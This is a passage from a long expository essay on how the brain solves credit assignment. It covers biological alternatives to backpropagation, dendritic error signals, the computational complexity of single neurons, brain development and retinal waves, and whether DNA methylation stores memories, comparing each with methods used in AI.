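Calculating B's share uses the −1.0, the strength of B's outgoing connection. A program stores this number in memory, where any line of code can read it. In a brain it would be a physical property of a synapse at the far end of B's axon, and signals normally travel along the axon towards that synapse, not back to B. A second set of fibres could carry errors back, but their synapses would have to match the strengths of the forward ones and stay matched as both sets changed. This is called the weight transport problem. A 2026 review, *Local processors*, gives the need for symmetric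 feedback pathways as one of the main reasons for thinking that backpropagation is biologically implausible.

Timing is also a problem, because a program finishes running the network forwards before it sends the errors backwards, whereas neurons in the cortex send signals up and down at the same time. A teaching signal from a higher area could therefore get mixed up with what the animal sees. According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, modellers have tried to separate the two with weak feedback connections, different time filters, separate neurons, separate parts of one neuron, and extra pathways that predict the unwanted signal and cancel it.

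None of this shows that the brain lacks neuron-specific errors, only that it can't obtain them in the way a computer does.

### Substitutes for backpropagation

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights. If these are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B in the example above, B's share has the wrong sign, and B's activity increases when it should decrease. But the output connections are also learning, and the same error raises B's output weight from −1.0 to about −0.2 by the time the network reaches the target, so more activity in B does much less harm. The forward connections have adapted to the random feedback. If the cortex works like this, its feedback fibres need not mirror the forward ones at birth, and the two should match better as learning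 goes on.

Feedback alignment does well on small problems, but Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that it did far worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. Getting the sign of each error right seems to matter more than getting its exact size. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (2026) proposes a way for spiking neurons to align the backward weights with the forward ones, and demonstrates it in a model of cortical circuits. Simulations like this weaken the case that the weight transport problem makes backpropagation impossible in a brain, but they can't show that real neurons use any particular solution.

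In predictive coding, each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below, and separate error neurons fire according to the mismatch. Synapses then change to reduce the mismatch, using only signals from neighbouring cells. If the theory is right, responses should weaken when an input becomes predictable. They do, as *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* notes, but neurons could also respond less to familiar inputs because they tire or because the animal stops paying attention.

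The 2026 paper *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model with error neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex and neurons that represent the world in layer 5. In simulations, variability in the error neurons easily disrupted learning because it could reverse the sign of an error, while the other neurons tolerated much more variability. Experimenters could test this by adding the same amount of noise to either layers 2 and 3 or layer 5. The model predicts that noise in layers 2 and 3 will harm learning much more.

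The third proposal uses the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their basal dendrites grow near the cell body and mostly receive bottom-up signals, such as sensory input. A long apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the cortex and branches into a tuft, which receives signals from higher areas. In the circuit that *Spike-based alignment learning* uses, nearby interneurons learn to imitate the activity of the layer above. When their imitation matches that activity, their signals cancel the feedback in the apical dendrite, and any feedback left over is the error. This theory predicts that the tuft will carry information missing from the cell body, that some of this information will be about errors, and that the sign of the error signal will depend on what the particular neuron contributes. The theory's weakness is that, according to the 2026 error-neuron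 paper, nobody has yet shown that dendritic errors can train networks of many areas.

### Learning over seconds, and more than one rule per cell

Experiments have found learning rules that none of these theories started from. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described one in 2017, after recording from single cells in the hippocampus while mice ran on a treadmill. Many cells there are place cells, which fire only at one spot along the track. The researchers injected current into a silent cell when the mouse reached a chosen spot, which caused a long surge of voltage called a plateau potential. After a few such laps, and sometimes only one, the cell fired near that spot without the injected current.

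The synapses that strengthened had been active within several seconds before or after the plateau, a window about a hundred times longer than the one for spike timing. The rule also breaks Hebb's condition, because the inputs had not helped make the cell fire. In 2021 Aaron Milstein, Magee and colleagues found that a plateau can also weaken synapses that are already strong, so that the place cell's preferred location shifts. Neuroscientists call this rule behavioural-timescale plasticity, and the best evidence for it comes from the hippocampus. It solves the problem of delay very well, but only part of the credit assignment problem, because something still has to determine which cells get a plateau and when.

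A single neuron can also use several rules at once. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses on pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the mouse cortex. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while those on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired. Blocking the cells from firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones, so the difference is more than a correlation.

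Recordings like these are difficult. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* describes one method, in which a fluorescent sensor shows when the neurotransmitter glutamate arrives at a synapse, and a microscope tracks the same synapses for weeks while a mouse learns a movement. The sensor doesn't measure how strongly the receiving cell responds. Still, earlier work with other methods points the same way. After mice learned to fear a sound, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found larger responses to it in the tufts of auditory neurons but not in their basal dendrites. A branch can even become more excitable as a whole, according to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, so synaptic strengths are not the only variables that learning changes. (Some researchers think that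 cells store memories in their interior as well.)

Both rules found in the 2025 study use only information from inside the cell, so neither explains how a synapse could respond correctly to a mistake that shows up several areas away. It therefore seems premature for Takaki Komiyama, who led the study, to say in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that it "fundamentally changes" how scientists understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The finding does change how long that solution is likely to be. Two rules per neuron are harder to discover than one, though they would add only a few lines to a program.

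### Looking for an error signal in a single neuron

Neuron-specific errors are hard to test for because nobody knows what a given neuron contributes to a tennis shot. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding for themselves what each neuron would contribute. The work, from Harnett's laboratory, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

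The researchers connected eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen and randomly divided the neurons into two groups. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned them away. The mouse got sugar water whenever the stripes reached the target within 28 seconds. At the start, the researchers set the threshold so that ordinary activity would succeed in about half the trials. Six mice improved over two weeks, mainly by quieting the neurons that turned the stripes the wrong way.

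During training, a microscope measured activity at two heights on each neuron's apical dendrite, one near the cell body and one near the tuft. The two sites were usually active together, but the upper signal was sometimes larger or smaller than expected from the lower one. When the stripes were approaching the target, the upper signal was relatively strong in the neurons that helped and relatively weak in those that hindered. When the stripes were moving away, the pattern reversed. All six mice showed this pattern. If the cortex used one broadcast error, the difference between the upper signal and its expected size should have moved in the same direction in both groups of neurons.

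These signals are faint. A computer using the differences across many neurons could correctly classify trials as successful or unsuccessful 57 per cent of the time before the outcome and 63 per cent of the time in the two seconds after it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the team activated inhibitory cells that suppress the tufts, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. This is consistent with a teaching signal, but the tufts may have other functions, which suppressing them throughout the task would also have disrupted.

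The team's findings don't quite match backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than how large it was. Francioni and colleagues think the signals might fit a relative of backpropagation in which each neuron gets a target for its activity. They don't know where the signals come from, or whether each brain area computes its own errors or passes them on to the next. Backpropagation is very good at this part of credit assignment. The mice could see their error on a screen, and the neurons that mattered were connected to it directly.

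In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action*, a study of frontal cortex, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. On trials where the right spout was correct, the share of licks that were aimed correctly but hit the left spout rose from 6 to 42 per cent. After 54 per cent of these mistakes, the mouse tried again in the correct direction.

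Some tufts became strongly active when the mouse made a mistake and corrected itself, but were much quieter when it made the same mistake and gave up. A plain error signal should have appeared both times. The activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick reached the spout, too late to have caused the correction. It might instead help the mouse learn from what it has just done, but Scheib and colleagues did not test this.

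These experiments favour theories in which dendrites carry the errors, and they count against the idea that the cortex learns only from broadcasts. They don't rule out predictive coding, because both teams recorded neurons in the fifth layer and the error neurons could be in the layers above. Further support for neuron-specific errors would strengthen Marblestone's view that AI already has adequate learning rules. It would also make a sudden leap in AI from studying the cortex less likely, since engineers would gain little from learning that the cortex approximates backpropagation, which they have used since 1986. Byrnes's view depends on the cortex doing something that backpropagation doesn't, and so far nobody has found that in these recordings.

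### How much one neuron computes

The missing ingredient may be inside the neuron. The artificial neurons in the example above multiply and add, but a real dendrite can amplify some combinations of inputs and suppress others. Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's firing rate takes a two-layer artificial network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body. More recent experiments, reviewed in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, found dendrites that respond most to an input just above their threshold and less to a stronger one. Such a dendrite can detect when exactly one of two signals is on, without a mixing cell.

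In a harder test in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London simulated a rat pyramidal neuron in detail and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers, a figure that is now often quoted. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that sharply amplify the current when enough inputs arrive together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer did well.

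In 2026 a team that included all three scientists compared 12 simulated human neurons with 12 simulated rat neurons. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. Each simulated neuron received random inputs in 12,000 runs of ten seconds, and an artificial network with three layers of 128 units learned to predict when the neuron would fire. The less accurate the network's predictions were, the higher the neuron scored on a complexity index.

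Every human neuron scored higher (0.31 to 0.43) than every rat neuron (0.19 to 0.25), according to the values the researchers posted in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best predictor of the score. The scores depend on the choice of a three-layer network, but *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a typical human neuron was also harder to imitate than a typical rat neuron by networks of every other depth tested.

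In AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, Segev calls a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The index makes the gap look larger than it is, because its logarithmic scale magnifies small errors. On the underlying measure, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0.5 is guessing, the three-layer network scored 0.997 to 0.998 for rat neurons and 0.993 to 0.996 for human neurons, across all 24 neurons. The simulations left out some of the active ion channels in real dendrites, so living cells may be harder to imitate.

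All these studies measure how a neuron responds to its inputs at a given moment, not how it learns. If a small network can imitate a neuron, a faithful copy of the cortex needs more computing power but no new idea, because its designers can use the same small network billions of times. The neuron's complexity would delay them only if its learning rule depended on that complexity. The different rules on apical and basal dendrites suggest that it might.

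### Known and unknown parts

The table lists the components of credit assignment in the brain. An AI method counts as equivalent if it does the same job, even if it needs far more data than a brain does.

| Component | What neuroscientists know | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses that change when two neurons are active together | Established; the exact rule during natural learning is disputed | Yes, but engineers seldom use it |
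| A third signal that acts on recently active synapses | Established for dopamine in the striatum, less clear in the cortex | Yes, eligibility traces |
| What dopamine measures | Disputed since 2022 | Yes, temporal-difference learning; the rival accounts are also easy to program |
| Learning from one event across several seconds | Established in the hippocampus, largely unknown elsewhere | Partly; a program can save a record at once, but training its weights usually takes many examples |
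| Different rules in different parts of a neuron | Direct evidence from Wright and colleagues, not yet a general picture | No standard equivalent |
| Errors specific to each neuron | Early evidence from mouse cortex | Yes, backpropagation |
| How those errors arise and pass through several areas | Unknown | Yes, backpropagation |
| What the cortex as a whole is learning to predict or improve | Unknown | Many candidates, such as predicting the next word |
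| Computation inside one neuron | Well studied in simulations; its role in learning is unknown | Yes, a small network with several layers |

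## How a brain wires itself as it grows

An engineer can create an artificial network instantly by filling in its weights with random numbers, whereas a brain has to grow from a single cell and starts learning long before it has finished growing. Copying only the adult brain's learning rules might therefore miss something that growth contributes. But much of what happens during growth solves construction problems that a computer doesn't have.

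### From stem cells to a working brain

Chemical gradients divide the embryo's brain into regions. Small groups of cells release signalling molecules that thin out as they spread, and other cells switch on different genes depending on the concentration around them. Suppose the concentration x micrometres from the source is 100 × e^(−x/100), and cells form one region where it is above 50 and another where it is between 20 and 50. The regions then end about 69 and 161 micrometres from the source. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* describes the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic's protomap hypothesis, in which such signals mark out the future areas of the cortex while it still consists mostly of stem cells.

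In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of one of these molecules, FGF8, at the back of the cortex in mouse embryos. Some of the mice grew a partial second copy of the area that handles touch from the whiskers. So a small change in one signal can rearrange a large part of the architecture.

The stem cells then produce neurons. Excitatory neurons climb towards the surface of the brain along the stem cells' long fibres, and later ones pass earlier ones, so the cortex fills from its deepest layer outwards. Inhibitory neurons migrate in from elsewhere. Rakic also proposed that the size of the cortex depends on how many times the founding stem cells double in number before they start making neurons. Ten extra doublings would multiply their number by 1,024, and the human cortex has roughly 1,000 times the surface area of a mouse's.

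The exact position of each neuron may not matter much. In reeler mice, a mutation prevents neurons that form later from moving past earlier ones, so the layers of the cortex end up roughly upside down. Yet neurons in their visual cortex respond to images much as those in other mice do. Reeler mice do walk badly, but mainly because their cerebellum is also malformed.

Each neuron sends out an axon, which grows towards some molecules and away from others. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their original targets, so the frogs struck downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct the mistake. *Constructive connectomics* suggests how a small amount of genetic information could specify long routes. Cells that descend from the same ancestor express similar genes, so repeated cell division leaves gradients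 of gene expression across the brain, which axons could follow.

A neuron's branches also have to spread out without tangling, while still touching the branches of other neurons. In the fruit fly, a single gene, Dscam1, can produce 38,016 versions of a surface protein. Each neuron makes a small, mostly random selection of them. When two branches of the same neuron touch, their matching proteins bind and the branches move apart. If every neuron picked ten versions at random, two neurons would share a version only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Mammals do something similar with combinations of several dozen proteins called protocadherins. The proteins work as serial numbers, and a computer program needs no equivalent mechanism because every artificial neuron already has an index.

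Neurons begin to fire before the senses deliver any useful input. This spontaneous activity refines the rough wiring, because connections that are active together tend to survive. Brains also grow more synapses than they keep. In the human visual cortex, synapse density peaks during the first year and later falls by roughly 40 per cent.

Some kinds of learning work best at certain ages, known as sensitive periods. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of a kitten for a few days in its fourth or fifth week, most cells in the visual cortex stopped responding to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no such effect.

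### Hiesinger's argument that growth has no shortcut

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, studies how genes wire the brains of fruit flies. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), he argues that nobody can work out the finished brain from the genome without running the growth process. Genes produce proteins that affect which genes become active next, so each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The genome contains far too little information to list the brain's connections, and Hiesinger thinks the growth process adds the rest, using time and energy.

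Hiesinger gives the example of an apple seed in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), a podcast interview. Someone who had never seen an apple tree could not work out its shape from the seed's DNA. A biologist who recognizes the sequence is only remembering what similar sequences grew into before.

His mathematical example is Rule 110, which fills a grid row by row. A cell is black if it or its right-hand neighbour was black in the row above, unless the cell and both its neighbours were all black. From one black cell, the first eight rows are:

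```
. . . . . . . #
. . . . . . # #
. . . . . # # #
. . . . # # . #
. . . # # # # #
. . # # . . . #
. # # # . . # #
# # . # . # # #
```

Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable first row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so no general method can predict everything the rule will eventually do. Hiesinger concludes that to know a distant row, one has to compute all the rows before it. He admits that Rule 110 is far too simple to be a model of brain development, but he thinks that if such a simple rule can be unpredictable, biologists should not expect a genome to be easier to predict.

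This shows only that growth might have no shortcut. Under Rule 90, which is just as short, a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the row above. If the first row has a single black cell, a simple formula gives any later row directly, even the millionth. The length of a rule therefore doesn't show whether there is a shortcut to its results, and growth could resemble either rule or fall somewhere in between.

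One of Hiesinger's own examples suggests that some features of development are quite predictable. When his laboratory kills half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system, the remaining cells still fill the space and form a normal-looking structure. A process that corrects such large errors can't depend on every earlier step going exactly right. Biologists can often predict which areas will form and roughly how they will connect, even though they may never be able to predict where a particular branch will grow.

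### Finished wiring or learning algorithm?

Someone who can see row 1,000 of the cellular automaton Rule 110 doesn't need to predict it, and neuroscientists can likewise study the grown brain instead of predicting it from the genome. Hiesinger's argument therefore rules out only one approach, deriving the brain's learning algorithm from DNA, and hardly anyone in AI was planning to do that.

Many details of the finished wiring also can't be essential to the learning algorithm. Identical twins share a genome, but chance makes their brains differ in many small connections, and both twins learn to talk. Whatever lets them learn must work despite those differences, so we should be able to describe it without listing the exact wiring of either brain. That description could still be long, and nobody has written it yet.

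Hiesinger's argument works much better for innate skills. One of his favourite examples is the monarch butterfly, which migrates thousands of kilometres along a route it has never flown. That ability must come from the details of circuits that growth produced. Byrnes puts circuits like these in the Steering Subsystem, and a general learner that never needs to migrate could leave them out.

Hiesinger makes only limited claims about AI. He told TechTalks in *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) that he saw no limit to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He thinks only the biological route could produce specifically *human* intelligence, and he finds "human-level" intelligence a confused goal. That leaves open whether a machine with a different kind of intelligence could do everything forecasters mean by AGI. LLMs do not develop through biological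 growth, yet they now do many things that people in 2021 would not have called narrow.

Hiesinger is more convincing when he points out that a brain has no "on" switch. An engineer finishes designing a network before training it, but an animal's brain keeps growing for years after it starts learning, and some of that growth can't finish properly without the right experience. The learning algorithm may therefore include a timetable that is hard to see in an adult brain. Development could give the algorithm a starting architecture, hyperparameters that change with age, and training data that the brain generates for itself.

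### Architecture and timing

Once the links between brain areas have been measured, a builder could copy the large-scale architecture without growing it or understanding how axons find their way. If the cortex has 180 areas, there are about 32,000 possible one-way links between them. A table with one byte for the strength of each link would take 32 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

Timing is more difficult, because a single adult brain provides no record of it. In the simplest case, a sensitive period is only one more factor in the learning rate:

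```
rate = base_rate * plasticity(region, age)
```

Experiments support the idea that the brain has an adjustable setting of this kind. Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that released too little GABA, the main inhibitory neurotransmitter. The sensitive period for vision did not open in these mice until the researchers gave them a drug that strengthens inhibition, and the drug worked even in adults. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues worked with adult rats, dissolving a mesh of molecules that forms around some neurons as they mature. Closing one eye then changed the rats' visual cortex, as it would in young animals.

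Some sensitivity to early experience may come from learning itself. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto (2019) trained ordinary image classifiers on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, even with a constant learning rate. An engineer would get this effect without adding a special mechanism. The experiments with drugs show that brains also have a separate control, but they don't show whether it makes brains learn better. It may mainly protect old skills or save energy.

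A simulation by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly provides some evidence that timing can matter for learning. His model of the visual cortex had one pathway for "where" things are and another for "what" they are. Byrnes, who cites this work, says the model learned nothing useful unless the "where" pathway learned before the "what" pathway started. If other brain-like designs behave like this, a researcher could discard the correct learning rule because it failed when all the areas started learning at once.

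In November 2025, *Nature* published a group of atlases that follow brain cells through development. For one, Hongkui Zeng's team at the Allen Institute in Seattle measured gene activity in more than half a million cells from the visual cortex of mice, from the embryo to adulthood. The broad classes of neuron all appeared before birth, but many of the finer types appeared later, some around the time the eyes open and others as the sensitive period for vision begins.

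Zeng's group also compared inhibitory neurons in different regions of the mouse brain. Those in the cortex and striatum kept diversifying into finer types long after birth, whereas most of those in the pallidum and septum had their final types before birth. This fits Byrnes's division fairly well, since the cortex and striatum are in his Learning Subsystem. But cells may diversify after birth on a genetic timetable, regardless of experience.

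An earlier experiment found that experience does play some part in forming cell types. Sarah Cheng, Larry Zipursky and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they raised mice in the dark, neurons in the upper layers of the visual cortex did not separate into their usual types, although those in the deeper layers did. Learning therefore produced some of the differences between cells in an adult atlas, and a builder might not have to specify those in advance. The developmental atlases show when genes become active, which helps in reconstructing the timetable, but they don't measure how strongly synapses change at each age.

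### Training data from the retina

Before an animal's eyes open, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across its retina without light. Cells that are close together fire at nearly the same time, so a learning rule that strengthens inputs active together can identify which fibres come from neighbouring parts of the eye. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that bursts more than three seconds apart carry little information about position.

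Disrupting the waves damages the brain's map of the visual world. Mice that lack one part of a receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine have abnormal waves during their first week. Fibres from their retinas still reach roughly the right place but spread too widely. In 2005, Jianhua Cang and colleagues found that the map in the visual cortex of these mice was imprecise. Signals from the two eyes also fail to separate properly in the thalamus.

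The direction of the waves also matters for development. Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported in 2021 that, shortly before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to move across the retina the way the scene will when the mouse walks forward. When the researchers disturbed this pattern, neurons that detect the direction of motion developed poorly.

AI developers would call this pretraining, a first round of training on data that differ from those of the final task. Byrnes thinks the comparison overstates the waves' importance. In an online exchange with a neuroscientist who studies spontaneous activity, he argued that the waves carry far too few bits to explain why brains learn from less data than artificial networks. He guessed that they contain a tiny fraction of one per cent of the information in an adult brain. He thought the waves might speed up development by a few days at most,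 since an animal gets plenty of real images once it opens its eyes.

The neuroscientist replied that evolution could have shaped spontaneous activity to suit each stage of development, starting coarse and becoming more detailed, whereas real images depend on the animal's surroundings. Early input might also have an unusually large effect because axons and dendrites are still moving. He conceded there was no direct evidence that the waves do anything real images couldn't.

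Byrnes is right that the waves contain little information about the world, but that information can still be useful. The first layers of any visual system need to learn that neighbouring points tend to change together and that edges are common. Waves contain both regularities, and a short program can generate as many waves as anyone wants. AI developers could therefore copy them easily, adding very little to the length of the learning algorithm. Experiments would have to show whether copying them is worthwhile.

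### Pretraining networks on waves

*ReWaRD* (Cappell, Stoll and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea using a simulator with settings for the shape, speed, duration and size of the waves. Four values for each of six settings gave 4,096 kinds of wave, and a network learned to identify the kind of wave from a single image. The researchers then trained the same network to recognize real objects in either CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, or ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 categories.

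| First round of training | Second round | Correct on test |
|---|---|---|
| none | CIFAR-100 | 60.3% |
| retinal waves | CIFAR-100 | 72.3% |
| computer-generated fractals | CIFAR-100 | 71.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-100 | 79.5% |
| none | ImageNet, learning rate 0.01 | 68.2% |
| retinal waves | ImageNet, learning rate 0.01 | 71.0% |
| none | ImageNet, learning rate 0.1 | 72.4% |
| retinal waves | ImageNet, learning rate 0.1 | 71.8% |

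A gain of 12 percentage points on CIFAR-100 is large, but fractals helped almost as much, so the benefit doesn't seem specific to waves. On ImageNet, the advantage disappeared when the researchers used a learning rate that suited the untrained network better. Real photographs also prepared the network for CIFAR-100 better than waves did, even though the wave set had about five times as many training images. That comparison favours the photographs, because people had labelled them with object categories. These results fit Byrnes's view that waves are a convenience, at least for a learner that will see plenty of real images.

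Cappell's team used labeled still images, but an unborn animal has no labels to learn from. Ligeralde and colleagues instead filmed waves in four mouse retinas and used the roughly 60,000 frames, without labels, to train a network to give similar outputs for consecutive frames and different outputs for distant ones. They then froze the network and trained only a final layer on real pictures. The wave training made the network clearly better at recognizing a picture that had shifted sideways or up and down, and slightly better at naming objects. A network trained on the frames in shuffled order did worse on shifted pictures than one with no wave training. This makes sense because a moving wave shows the same shape in many positions.

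Transformers are a harder test because, unlike most image networks, they have no built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers with 23 to 36 million weights on simulated waves, with settings that match chick retinas. The training rule made the network's responses to images within the same 300 milliseconds more similar. With up to 160,000 images, the early layers became sensitive to the angles of edges, while the later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour and had units that responded to larger parts of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features. None of them appeared in the transformers when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

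Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is no need to give genes a central role in organizing the visual system. In an animal, genes would have to provide everything the researchers supplied by hand, including the layers, the training rule and the wave generator. The experiment also shows only that learning *can* produce these features, and in animals, columns for the left and right eye can form without any signals from the eyes. For AI, the interesting finding is that a standard transformer with a standard kind of training made good use of the waves, without needing an undiscovered cortical algorithm. The researchers did not report whether the networks became better at any task.

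### Growing artificial networks

Other researchers have tried to grow the network itself. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (Raghavan and Thomson, 2019) describes an algorithm that grows a layered network from a single cell. Spontaneous waves of activity then organize the connections between layers, using a rule based on the timing of spikes.

*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) lets the spontaneous activity itself evolve. Before a network gets any input from its environment, a small random process supplies signals in place of the senses:

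next input = input + α × (μ − input) + noise

If μ is 0 and α is 0.1, an input of 1 falls to 0.9 plus or minus some noise, so activity changes smoothly. Training adjusts α, μ and the pattern of the noise. The same plasticity rules then operate before and after real experience begins. This is close to the neuroscientist's suggestion that evolution tailors the data to the learner.

The genome in *MorphoNAS* (2025) is closer to a biological one. It has settings for three chemical signals and thresholds at which cells divide, become neurons or grow axons. Two more numbers control how far axons reach and how often they connect. On a grid of 20 by 15 positions, one evolved genome grew a network of 31 neurons and 87 connections that matched the structural features the researchers had specified, such as the number of neurons. This shows that the rules can build a chosen structure, but not that the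 structure is good at learning.

Growing animals also have to keep functioning while their brains change. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) addresses this with a small evolved program that takes the positions of neurons and the animal's age and outputs the connections for that age. Optimizing the program at a few ages was typically enough to keep performance high at all the others. The researchers decided in advance which neurons exist at each age and where they are, so the program only has to connect them.

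*Structure as Computation* (2026) describes a simulated development that produced 5,000 cells, only 85 of which matured into neurons, with 200,400 synapses among them. The network began at chance on handwritten digits and got 92.15 per cent right after a single pass through the training examples. Other runs scored between 89 and 94 per cent. A network with no hidden neurons usually gets around 90 per cent right after one pass, so the grown structure probably contributed little, if anything, to the score.

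In 2021 Hiesinger said that nobody had yet shown what a grown network could do that deep learning couldn't, and these newer experiments haven't shown it either. One reason is the amount of computation required. A researcher has to simulate perhaps hundreds of steps of growth before a network can attempt a task, then change the genome slightly and start again. Hiesinger suspects that computers are still too slow, and compares this to deep learning before fast computers made it practical. He may be right, but deep learning had convincing small demonstrations before it had large computers.

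### What a builder could skip, copy or miss

An AI builder could skip most of the steps between the first stem cells and the finished wiring. Cells use migration, axon guidance and the Dscam1 proteins that identify each neuron to assemble a network themselves, but a program can connect any two neurons directly. Growing surplus synapses and then removing them also seems unnecessary for learning, though pruning a trained network can reduce the computation needed to run it. The large-scale links between areas are worth copying once somebody has measured them. Retinal waves are easy to copy and may help a system that has little real data.

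The developmental timetable is the most likely missing piece. Byrnes would be very surprised if better starting weights or a better training order closed much of the gap to AGI, because AI researchers have already explored both thoroughly. But most of that work used networks that train as a single unit, and O'Reilly's model suggests that order may matter more when several areas have to learn from one another. Innate rewards and newborns' attention to faces may also have to arrive at the right ages. With 180 areas and only five possible starting times for each, there are more than 10¹²⁵ timetables, too many to try. AI developers would probably have to take the main features from measurements of young animals, but those measurements exist for only a few areas, mostly in the visual system.

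## Whether chromatin and RNA hold part of the algorithm

Cells time their development by switching genes on and off, partly through chemical marks on chromatin, which is DNA together with the proteins it winds around. Neurons keep changing these marks in adulthood, including while an animal learns. Some researchers think that the marks, or RNA molecules that help to place them, store memories. If so, part of the brain's learning happens inside cells, where neither a map of the connections between neurons nor a recording of their electrical activity would show it.

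### How a cell marks its chromatin

The best-known mark is the methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens. *Where Environment Meets Cognition* describes how enzymes called DNA methyltransferases move a methyl group from a donor molecule to the DNA letter C, mostly where the next letter is G (a CpG site). Methyl groups near the start of a gene usually keep its activity low by blocking proteins that would switch it on and attracting others that repress it.

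Acetyl groups mostly have the opposite effect. DNA winds around clusters of eight histone proteins, whose tails stick out. According to *Epigenetic Alterations Are Critical for Fear Memory Consolidation and Synaptic Plasticity*, one set of enzymes attaches acetyl groups to the tails, which loosens the chromatin and makes the genes there easier to read. Another set removes the acetyl groups.

Marks like these could do three jobs in a brain. They help fix a cell's type, so a neuron doesn't start behaving like a liver cell. They may also control which cells can learn, and when. They might also store what the animal has learned.

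Only the last two jobs could change the learning algorithm. Fixing cell types is essential for growing a brain, but a builder can observe the finished types directly. Control over which cells learn would act as a hyperparameter that varies by cell. Stored memories are learned content, not part of the algorithm, but the brain would need a different learning rule to write them than the ones that change synapses.

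### Crick's puzzle

In 1984 Francis Crick asked how a memory can outlast the molecules that hold it. People remember their childhoods for decades, but cells replace most of their proteins within days to months. If half of the molecules at a synapse disappear every five days, about one in 10²² remains after a year.

Crick suggested that proteins could hold a mark in pairs. When the cell replaces one protein in a marked pair, the new one lacks the mark, but an enzyme recognizes the half-marked pair and marks the new protein. The pair loses its mark only if the cell replaces both proteins before the enzyme acts. If each protein lasts a week on average, a pair keeps its mark for about 84 weeks when repair takes an hour, and for about 97 years when repair takes a minute.

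Cells already do this with DNA. When a cell divides, each daughter gets one old strand with its methyl groups and one new strand without them, and an enzyme called DNMT1 adds the missing ones. The biologist Robin Holliday suggested in 1999 that long-term memory might use methylation too. Mature neurons don't divide and keep the same DNA for life, so their DNA is a reasonable place to look for a lasting record. But Crick's pairs would work equally well at a synapse, where he imagined them, so the puzzle by itself is no reason to prefer DNA.

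### Methylation and fear memory

In *Covalent Modification of DNA Regulates Memory Formation* (2007), Courtney Miller and David Sweatt tested whether rats need methylation to form a memory. They gave the rats a mild shock in an unfamiliar box. A rat that remembers the shock freezes when it returns to the box. This training increased the activity of two methyltransferase genes in the hippocampus.

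Alzforum's *Heavy Methyl* reports that an hour after training, methylation of PP1, a gene that suppresses memory, had increased more than a hundredfold. The gene for reelin, a protein that helps to remodel synapses, had lost methylation and was producing almost twice as much RNA. Neither the box nor the shock alone changed PP1 methylation. PP1's RNA fell only slightly, probably because very few copies of the gene had carried the mark before training and most still didn't afterwards.

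Miller and Sweatt also infused drugs that block methyltransferases into the hippocampus. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* reports that rats treated right after training did not freeze the next day. Infusions six hours after training did not have this effect. The rats that had forgotten could learn the task when retrained, so the drugs had not simply damaged the hippocampus.

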